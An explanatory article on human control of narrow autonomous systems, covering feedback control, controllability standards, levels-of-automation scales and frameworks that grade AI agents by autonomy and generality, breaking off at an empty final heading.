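# Keeping Narrow Autonomous Systems Under Human Control, and How They Differ from General AI

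## What do automation, autonomy and control mean?

A narrow autonomous system is a machine that carries out one task, or a small family of tasks, in a bounded setting without step-by-step human direction. Examples include ship autopilots, factory robots, robot lawnmowers and some air-defence weapons. People have long built such machines and worked out ways to control them. According to *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, James Watt patented a governor that regulated the speed of steam engines in 1788, and the Sperry company developed the first autopilot in 1912. General AI is AI that is competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including ones nobody built it for. It is far newer, and it is an open question how many of the older control methods apply to it.

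Automation is the easiest of the three terms to define. It means a machine carrying out a function that a person would otherwise perform. Autonomy and control are harder to define, and a household thermostat is a useful first example for both.

### The thermostat

It is 50°F outside, and someone in a house with a gas furnace sets the thermostat to 65°F. The temperature the person wants is called the set point. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room's temperature, and a controller, also in the thermostat, compares it with the set point. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. The furnace is the actuator, the part that can change the thing under control. As the room warms, the sensor's new readings go back to the controller, which compares them with the set point. This return path is called feedback. The furnace shuts off a little above 65°F,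 the house loses heat through its walls, and the furnace lights again a little below 65°F.

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses a car with cruise control to show how much feedback helps. Near 65 mph, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each percent of uphill grade subtracts 5 mph, so the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w is the grade. A controller without feedback ("open-loop") sets the throttle to u = r/10, where r is the target speed. The resulting speed is y = r − 5w, so a 1% hill slows the car by 5 mph. A controller with feedback reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to ten times the error, u = 10(r − y). Substituting gives 101y = 100r − 5w, so the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph.

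One drawback is that the car now settles at about 64.4 mph on level ground, though a designer can correct for that by raising the reference slightly. A bigger multiplier would shrink the error further, but beyond some point the corrections make things worse, as when a public-address system picks up its own loudspeakers and squeals. Still, the car holds its speed on hills without advance information about them, which is a large part of why people can leave such machines unattended.

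### Choosing actions and choosing goals

A thermostat does one job by a fixed rule. A robot lawnmower has more options. It can pass a deckchair on the left or the right, cut the far corner first, or return to its dock before the battery runs down. The owner sets the goal (short grass, inside the boundary) and leaves the route to the machine. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a report to the US Department of Defense, places the start of autonomy at about this point. It classes a system as automated if its rules permit no deviation, and as autonomous if it can "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, as quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).

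Some machines also set part of the goal. A learning thermostat uses a motion detector to register when people are at home, and from that pattern it chooses a temperature for each part of the day, which the occupants used to set by hand. These temperatures are intermediate goals that still serve the occupants' larger goal of a comfortable house.

Whether the lawnmower counts as autonomous depends on the definition. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a joint standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal, or the domain people intended it for, "without external intervention, control or oversight". The lawnmower doesn't meet that definition, and neither does nearly anything else sold as autonomous. *An Introduction to Autonomy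 in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) starts from a much broader idea, a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, which even a toaster has. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) falls between the two. It defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and warns that autonomy and AI are different things.

Autonomy in the graded sense, the most useful one for comparing machines, is how far a system selects and carries out actions without outside direction. Several bodies have published numbered scales of it, which rarely agree. Autonomy also varies by function within a single machine, so a description of a machine as autonomous has to specify the function. A car that drives itself across town has a great deal of autonomy in steering and braking but none in choosing the destination. For this reason, Scharre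 (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls the question of when machines will reach "full autonomy" meaningless.

A system's autonomy also does not depend on how broad its abilities are. ISO/IEC describe narrow AI as focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem, and general AI as handling a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, though they note that many people reserve the second term for systems that can do everything a human can. A robotic lawnmower is narrow but can work alone all afternoon, while a general system that only answers the questions it is given has little autonomy. Narrow systems can also be complex and powerful, such as a chess program that beats every human player.

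### In, on and out of the loop

The lawnmower also illustrates three phrases that come up often in arguments about control. If it stops whenever its camera picks up an object it cannot classify, sends a picture to the owner's phone, and waits for permission to continue, the owner is *in the loop*, because each such action needs a person's approval. If it steers round the object by itself while the owner watches with a stop button at hand, the owner is *on the loop*, able to veto what the mower does, but it proceeds unless somebody objects. If it runs while the owner is at work and has no means of reaching it, the owner is *out of the loop* and has no part in what happens after the start.

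The mower and its program could be nearly identical in all three cases. As Scharre and Horowitz point out, the phrases describe a relationship between a person and a machine, not the machine's sophistication or the stakes. They compare a toaster with a land mine. Both work by very simple switches, and both have humans out of the loop once active. The label also depends on the circumstances of use. Most toasters have a cancel button, so a person standing nearby is arguably on the loop, while a mower's owner who has fallen asleep on the terrace is not really on the loop because they can't supervise it.

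### Controllability

For a person on the loop to be any use, the machine has to be one that a person can actually affect. The same two standards bodies took this up in a technical specification numbered TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). They define controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. (Control theorists have an older, mathematical sense of the word.) The controller is an authorised human or some other external agent, possibly another piece of software. A system has this property if it meets two conditions:

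1. It can represent its states to the controller, well enough that the controller can control it.
2. It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A mower with an excellent phone display but a broken stop button fails the second condition. Failing the first is less obvious but nearly as bad. If the stop button works but nothing shows whether the blade is still turning, the owner has to guess before reaching underneath.

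The two conditions apply the thermostat's feedback loop to a person supervising a machine. ISO/IEC use "control" in the engineering sense of monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any mismatch. The furnace controller did this for the room, and the owner does it for the mower, with eyes or a phone display as the sensor and the stop button as the actuator. The owner needs both connections to close the loop.

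Much of the design work goes into deciding what counts as a state. According to the specification, each state should be meaningful for the task, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified people, and be reachable by a defined set of operations. A mower's states are easy to list: docked, cutting, returning and halted. When a system's behaviour depends on a very large number of continuously varying internal parameters, someone has to decide how to group their values under a few labels. Poorly chosen labels could be meaningful for the task on paper but leave the controller badly informed.

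### A lawnmower loses its radio link

The remaining terms are easiest to understand through a single mishap. A mower takes commands by radio from its owner's phone and has a red button on its lid. The radio receiver and the button are both *control points*, parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control.

On Saturday the owner goes away and hands the mower over to a neighbour. This is a *transfer of control*. The owner's phone must release the control points and the neighbour's phone must take them over, ideally confirming that it has. The handover does not itself make the mower do anything, but things can go wrong because for a few seconds the owner and the neighbour may each believe that the other is in charge.

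The radio link drops while the mower is halfway across the lawn. The neighbour's display freezes and the stop command doesn't reach the mower, so both conditions of controllability have failed, at least over that link. ISO/IEC define an *out of control state* as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible control instructions. A broken communication link is first on their list of causes, followed by defects in the system, shortage of resources and security problems. The mower can be out of control even while it cuts straight stripes, because nobody could change what it does next if a toddler walked out of the house.

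The mower as a whole is still under control as long as the neighbour can reach the red button and it works, because an instruction can still get to the machine. But the *cost of control* is higher. This term covers the resources an intervention uses and its effects on the surroundings. Here, these are a run across the garden, some risk of injury to the neighbour's feet, and an unfinished lawn. A second control point that shares nothing with the radio is worth having because it can still work when the radio fails.

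A better design would have the mower stop its own blade after a few seconds without a signal, rather than rely on the neighbour's running. It would then be in a *safe state*, one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. On a very strict reading, a halted mower with a dead radio might not qualify, since remote control is still lost. But it seems reasonable to call it safe if the blade is still and the lid button works. Every other state counts as unsafe, including any that is merely uncertain, so a frozen display that last read "halted" does not establish that the mower is safe.

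### When "off" is not safe

The automatic stop is a simple fix because a lawnmower without power stays still. Many other machines can't be switched off so safely. A Segway, the two-wheeled vehicle that a standing rider steers by leaning, stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, and the textbook chapter from Pearson uses it as the example of a system that falls over if someone turns the control off. A furnace is an in-between case, since turning it off is fine for an evening but may burst the pipes over a week in January.

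An aircraft in flight is hard to stop safely because its safe state is parked on the ground, and it has to keep flying competently for some minutes to get there. An order to "stop" therefore has to mean "land", and landing requires working sensors and actuators and a pilot or program able to land the aircraft. Engineers call whatever takes over when a system fails its "fallback". A mower's fallback can be a spring and a switch, but an aircraft's has to be nearly as capable as the system it replaces.

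### Stopping, steering and doing what people meant

"Under control" can thus mean that someone can stop the machine, that someone can steer it from what it is doing to another particular thing they want, or that it does what people meant it to do in the first place. People arguing about autonomous machines often slip from one of these meanings to another.

Stopping a machine requires the least from the machine and its operator. The person pressing a robotic mower's red button doesn't need to understand its route planner or know why it has gone wrong. Steering requires more, because there must be a command for the desired action and the machine must be able to carry it out. The two conditions in TS 8200 concern stopping and steering. They help with the third question only indirectly, by letting a controller notice that something is wrong. A system can do exactly what its makers intended even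 when nobody can stop or steer it, as a firework usually does once its fuse is lit.

The opposite combination is more common with automation. One example in the textbook comes from a co-author's home, where a kitchen renovation put new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the oven warms the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and the study gets cold. Every component works, and anyone can switch the system off or fix the problem by turning up the dial. But the family wanted a warm house, and the system regulates the temperature only at the thermostat. Feedback keeps a sensor's reading near the set point, but it doesn't ensure that the reading is the right thing to regulate.

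Somebody has to notice the discrepancy, which is easy in a cold study but may be difficult when a machine is working out of sight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* reports that the Defense Science Board asked for designs that let people (or other machines) readily determine whether a deployed system is working reliably and "within its envelope of competence", and act if it is not. This requires more than a status display. The thermostat by the oven could accurately report 65 degrees, furnace off and no fault while the study stayed cold.

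People can fail in the same way. The chapter from Pearson retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. An automatic controller with its sensor under the same tap would have failed too, although the textbook uses the story to show that automatic control is sometimes better than manual. The worker was in plain view, was following the instruction exactly, and would presumably have stopped if told to.

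## How are degrees of automation classified?

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe only three positions for a person, which is too coarse for many design decisions. Since the 1970s, engineers, psychologists and standards bodies have published finer scales. Some grade machines by how much say a person has in a decision, others by which parts of a job the machine does, who takes over when it fails, or whether it can change its own purpose. The same machine can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another.

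An imaginary pipeline inspection robot illustrates the differences. This battery-powered crawler travels through an empty oil pipe, trailing a cable, and measures the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. Its software compares the readings with last year's and flags thin spots. If a reading is odd, the crawler backs up, scans the patch again and reports the repeat scan. At a partly closed valve, it sends a picture up the cable and waits for an engineer's approval to squeeze through. At the end, the software recommends one stretch of pipe for replacement, and the engineers decide whether to dig. If the crawler gets stuck, it stops, and a crew winches it out.

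### Ten levels of say in a decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) published a scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remote-controlled underwater machines. Most people who proposed later scales built on it or argued with it. At the time, divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone on the sea floor. Researchers at MIT were trying a compromise, in which a computer ran short stretches of a task under a person's supervision. For example, an operator could program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, control went back to the operator.

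With control passing back and forth like this, it helps to have words for who is deciding what at a given moment. In the summary that most later writers use, the ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
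6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

At level 5, the person is "in the loop": the machine acts only if they approve. At level 6, they are "on the loop", and the machine acts unless they object. This difference matters a great deal if the person is slow or distracted, because the machine will act without a response from them. From level 7 to level 9, the machine's authority to act stays the same, but it reports less to the person. The scale therefore combines two quantities, authority and reporting, and there is no reason to think its steps are equal in size.

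The crawler operates at different levels for different tasks, so an average level wouldn't describe anything it does. It rescans odd patches and reports this afterwards (level 7), waits for approval at the valve (level 5), and only suggests which stretch to replace (level 4).

### Four functions, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can make each function anything from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, a monitor can raise an alarm about a patient's symptoms, diagnostic software can interpret them, another program can recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump can deliver it. A doctor can use any one of these without the others.

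The crawler acquires and analyses information almost entirely by itself. Its decision-making is partly automated, since it chooses when to rescan but has no authority over repairs. It drives automatically but does no digging.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing these degrees mainly by their effects on the people who work with the machine, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Engineers can tolerate some false alarms from the crawler because someone reviews the readings before anyone digs. If the same software controlled an excavator, each false alarm would cause an unnecessary dig.

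The drawback of a four-part profile is that it can't always show which of two machines is more automated overall. A fire sprinkler analyses almost nothing but acts entirely on its own, while diagnostic software may analyse a great deal and take no action. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give analysis relative to action, and there is no agreed weighting.

### Six levels for cars

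The scale that the public is most likely to have met is the one for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, is the current version of a document that this engineering association first issued in 2014. It depends on three terms:

- The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to it. Choosing the destination is not part of it.
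- The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a feature, such as dry motorways in daylight.
- The *fallback* is the response when the feature fails or the car leaves that domain. Either a person resumes driving, or someone or something brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
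|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited domain |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Wherever a human could reasonably drive |

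The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3, when they no longer have to watch the road. At Level 4, they also no longer have to be ready to take over. If the person in a Level 3 car doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car may stop in its lane. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even after a complete power failure.

A level applies to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. The level also records the role that the design assigns to a person, not whether the person performs it. In SAE International's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

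A higher level does not mean a more capable machine. A Level 4 shuttle might only circle a car park at walking pace, while a Level 2 car steers itself for hours at 110 km/h. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) makes a similar distinction for spacecraft, separating autonomy levels, which usually assign roles to people and machines, from readiness levels, which grade technical maturity. J3016 also leaves out automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment, so a car that can brake by itself in an emergency may still be at Level 0.

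The joint ISO/SAE International edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) avoids the word "autonomous" and lists it as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic".

J3016 covers only roads, but people in other fields have borrowed its structure. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses it for AI agents. By analogy, the crawler does all the driving and watching itself inside an empty pipe, and the partly closed valve marks the edge of its domain. Its level depends on the fallback. If a stalled crawler can safely sit in the pipe until Monday, stopping is a minimal risk condition and the crawler resembles a Level 4 car. If oil has to flow again by morning, a crew must stand ready to pull the crawler out, which is closer to Level 3.

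### A scale with autonomy at the top

ISO/IEC, which defines autonomy strictly, classifies automation into seven levels, from 0 to 6. The first six have names similar to those used for cars: no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system with full automation performs its entire mission without outside intervention. Systems at all six levels count as "heteronomous", meaning that something outside the system governs it.

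*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that the standard reserves the word "autonomy" for level 6, where a system can change its own goal or domain. Up to level 5, a machine does more and more of a mission that somebody gave it. A system could in principle change its mission while performing its chosen tasks badly, so level 6 is hard to understand as just a further step in the same progression.

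The 2024 paper notes that other writers define autonomy as the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment. It therefore grades supervision and capability independently. Its capability scale runs from a fixed, transparent program to a system that modifies or copies itself.

The crawler is not autonomous under the ISO/IEC table, but its level of automation depends on its mission. If the mission is to survey the pipe, the crawler has high automation because it needs help only at the valve. If the mission is to keep the pipe from leaking, partial automation fits better because engineers and diggers do most of the work.

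| Scale | What it grades | The crawler's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978) | A person's say in one decision | 7 for rescanning, 5 at the valve, 4 for replacing pipe |
| Four functions (2000) | Each part of a task separately | High for sensing and analysis, mixed for deciding, split between driving and digging for action |
| Car levels, by analogy | Who drives and who is the fallback | Level 3 or 4 of 5 |
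| AI standard (2022) | How much of a mission needs no outside help, then power to change the mission | Usually level 4 of 6, and not autonomous |

A salesperson could call this crawler "highly autonomous" and a standards lawyer could say it isn't autonomous at all, without either getting a fact wrong. Even identical labels can mislead. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) applies "full automation" to a system that makes and executes its own mission plans, even though people still review its decisions on a regular schedule and help set the mission's parameters.

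### Does the level predict what happens when automation fails?

Designers also want to predict how raising a machine's level of automation will affect a crew's performance. The usual prediction is that more automation improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", from the saying that taller trees fall farther.

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a function, extended to later functions such as deciding and acting, or both. None of the experiments compared a high level of an early function with a low level of a later one, so the sprinkler problem didn't arise. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation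 and again by results, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

Routine performance rose with the degree of automation, with an average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments. But the higher the degree of automation, the worse people performed when it broke down and they had to resume the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness, people's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing, also fell (−0.29, from 11 experiments). Self-reported workload tended to fall too, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (−0.24, p = 0.056). Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose sharply in two, and showed no relation in four. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on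 Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe similarly mixed findings in research on cars.

The most striking result came from six experiments that compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. More automation was associated with better routine performance (tau = +0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (tau = −0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They advised keeping operators partly involved in deciding and acting if recovery from failures is a serious concern. They found no safe middle level, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

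The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, judging by their individual results. Tau also reflects the direction of differences, not their size. In an experiment with two conditions, one significant difference gives a tau of +1 or −1, whether people took two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

### The dispute over levels

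David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who had co-written one of the later scales, became concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he wanted research to move closer to real working conditions and called for finer-grained models. But he favored keeping levels, partly because they are convenient and partly because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of both the four-function model and the meta-analysis, also defended levels. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

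Jamieson and Skraaning were ready to consider dropping levels of automation. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and their routine performance was worse with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, while airline pilots did better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The degree of automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and the operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, although it had been predicted to get worse.

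They concluded that levels might predict how people perform on simple tasks, but not how professionals perform on complex ones. That seems right as a warning to designers, but it doesn't show that professionals escape the lumberjack effect. Of these five experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, which matters most for safety.

Some practitioners had already given up on levels for more mundane reasons. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had first used rigid definitions of automation levels for the cockpit. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked from less to more automated. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.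 At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

### Levels as a plan for building machines

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force called the Pentagon's many studies of levels of autonomy "counter-productive". The armed services had spent time and money defining the levels, then treated them as a plan for what to build next. According to the board, this focused attention on what the computer could do rather than on how it would work with its operators. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings.

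The board also objected that a mission has no single level. A drone might fly between waypoints by itself while a person points its camera, and then return to base by itself if the radio link drops. The division of labour differs between functions at any one moment and changes as the mission goes on. The board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways instead:

- by user, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander;
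- by phase of the mission, from launch to landing;
- by the trade-offs involved, such as a plan that is optimal in expected conditions but fails badly in unexpected ones.

This scheme gives no overall grade, so it would be of little use to someone comparing two drones in a catalogue, but the board wanted to help people design drones.

The board thought the military had misread Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation, which it regarded as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

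Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues took the point about collaboration further in their work on "coactive design". They argue that designers should start from how a person and a machine depend on each other during a task, rather than from how to divide the task between them. The engineers need to observe what the crawler is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it if necessary. Giving the crawler more to do can increase all these needs. Two crawlers at the same level of automation could differ greatly in how well they meet them, much as two mowers with identical stop buttons can differ in whether the display shows that the blade is still turning.

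### High automation with high human control

A one-dimensional scale suggests that every gain in automation costs some human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this and puts the two on separate axes, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer cuts |
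| **Low human control** | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, recommends combining high automation with high human control for most complex and poorly understood tasks. He accepts that airbags have to work without human control because there is no time for a person to intervene. He also thinks people can have too much control, and some designs limit it. Aircraft interlocks keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and self-cleaning ovens stay locked above 600°F.

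Shneiderman's argument is convincing for whole machines, but it doesn't remove the trade-off within a single decision. If the crawler stops waiting for approval at the valve, the engineer has less say over what happens there. Control and automation can rise together because they usually concern different functions. For example, automatic thickness measurements give engineers more control over which stretch of pipe to replace, because without the measurements they would be guessing. This fits well with the four-function model, though Shneiderman thinks that model still implies that full automation is the goal. His own scheme has a practical weakness too, because neither axis has a unit. Two designers could disagree about whether a machine has high human control and have no agreed measurement to settle it.

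### What levels are still good for

Levels of automation still work as a shared vocabulary. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview about the revision of J3016, explains that the scale exists mainly because regulations, standards and guidance need precise terms that everyone uses in the same way. New scales continue to appear for the same reason, such as ISO 7334 (ISO, 2025), which defines levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery but sets no requirements for the machines.

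Levels can also rank two versions of one machine that differ in a single function. A crawler that passes valves without asking for approval is more automated than one that asks, and people can agree on that without deciding how either compares with a drone. In a contract, "asks before passing a valve, reports rescans afterwards, never orders a repair" would be more informative than "Level 4 crawler", and each phrase corresponds to a level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

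The automation levels for cars work fairly well because each number is tied to a duty. A buyer who learns that a feature is Level 2 knows that the driver must still watch the road, however the feature is marketed.

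## How does a narrow autonomous system differ from general AI?

Like the robot lawnmower, a simple homing torpedo is narrow but highly autonomous. After launch, it finds and attacks a target by itself, and nobody can call it back. A chatbot has broad abilities but little autonomy. It can draft a contract, explain photosynthesis and find the bug in a program, but it produces text only when somebody types a request.

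A narrow autonomous system is therefore not just a weaker form of general AI. Most numbered scales of automation would rank the torpedo far above the chatbot but do not measure the range of tasks each can do. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several schemes that also grade this range.

### Performance and breadth

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the best-known frameworks for classifying AI systems, called "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It grades systems on performance and generality. According to the definitions quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is how a system compares with human-level ability at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

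Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The table has separate columns for narrow and general systems. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso system and the chess program Stockfish as a narrow superhuman one. Morris and colleagues rated the general chatbots of that time only as "emerging".

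Stockfish could improve for another decade and still be classified as narrow rather than general. Its classification also stays the same whether it suggests moves to a person or plays online by itself, because the categories don't depend on autonomy.

### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy and generality separately and add two more dimensions. Each runs from 0 to 5:

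- *Autonomy* has levels adapted from those for cars.
- *Efficacy* is a system's power to affect its environment. It combines the size of the effect with how much the environment matters, so a robot with a limited set of physical actions scores 3, the same as a program with complete control of a simulation.
- *Goal complexity* runs from a single goal pursued directly, through many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order, to goals that the system generates for itself.
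- *Generality* runs from one task (1), through a family of related tasks (2) and several different domains (3), to every human cognitive task (5).

They scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

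ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so newer models would need new scores, but the pattern is still useful. The Waymo car has the most autonomy and the most effect on the world, yet it is less general than either language model. AlphaGo, which can only play Go, ties with Claude on autonomy.

Tools also change how directly a system can act. A chatbot that can only answer affects the world through its readers, while Claude with tools could operate a computer itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can therefore have very different profiles, depending on what developers connect it to.

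Some of the scores are debatable. AlphaGo gets only a 3 for autonomy because people had to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and see that it followed tournament protocol. It chose its moves without help, so a higher score for playing Go seems just as reasonable. As with the pipeline crawler, the score depends on which functions count.

### Eight dimensions

In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of York, argue that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions still miss too many distinctions. They object that the scheme puts freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight on one scale, when a machine that rarely needs help may still be watched constantly, perhaps because the law requires it. They also object that it doesn't distinguish simple physical surroundings from complex ones.

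INSYTE scores a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, in four pairs:

- how much of the job its designers left unspecified, and how well it adapts to change;
- the breadth and depth of its functions;
- how varied its environment is, and how fast that changes;
- how far it can work without human intervention, and without human oversight.

Six levels on eight dimensions allow 6⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 million. Nobody needs that many categories, but separating the dimensions does reveal patterns that a single scale conceals. One worked example concerns three components from an imaginary maker of driving systems:

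| Dimension | Emergency braking | Motorway overtaking | Junctions and roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth of functions | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Variety of environment | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence from oversight | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The component with the broadest abilities is the least independent. Emergency braking does one job and mostly needs no supervision. The junction component has to stop, yield, merge and work out what pedestrians intend to do, so its developers still monitor it continuously. A single scale for autonomy and sophistication would therefore misplace at least one of these components.

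Choosing the scores still takes judgement. Porter and colleagues also score four versions of a robot that inspects solar farms. The second and third versions use the same methods to plan routes, avoid obstacles and classify panels. Porter and colleagues justify the two versions' underspecification scores in identical words, but give one a 2 and the other a 3. Both presumably deserve the same score, and two teams scoring different machines could easily disagree by more than one point.

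### Autonomy as a setting

Developers can also change an AI agent's autonomy without changing its abilities. An agent here is software that contains one or more AI models and acts in some environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates them with an agent whose user wants a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model, tools and environment at every level.

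1. As an *operator*, the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a page on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's plan and splits the tasks with it. The user might keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take direct control.
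4. As an *approver*, the user is involved mainly in decisions with serious consequences.
5. As an *observer*, the user watches and can do little except stop the agent in an emergency.

The agent could be equally good at research in all five cases. A narrow agent with few abilities can also have a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs in the background all day, doing large numbers of sums without supervision.

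Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned a similar idea into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and then decide what it may do, from A1 (it acts only when a person calls it) to A5 (it runs operations within policies people set beforehand). The decision depends heavily on whether people can undo a mistake. A programmer can usually reverse a change that a coding agent has saved, but nobody can reverse a command that has set off a chemical reaction. The company applied the procedure to a data-engineering agent and gave it less permission than its abilities would have allowed.

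In this procedure, an agent's capability also limits its permission level. An agent at C1, which can recognise patterns but not plan, can get no more than A1. That may be sensible for office software, but it doesn't describe older machines well. A thermostat can't plan either, yet people leave it alone for months. They can trust it with that much independence because it can only turn a furnace on and off.

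### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

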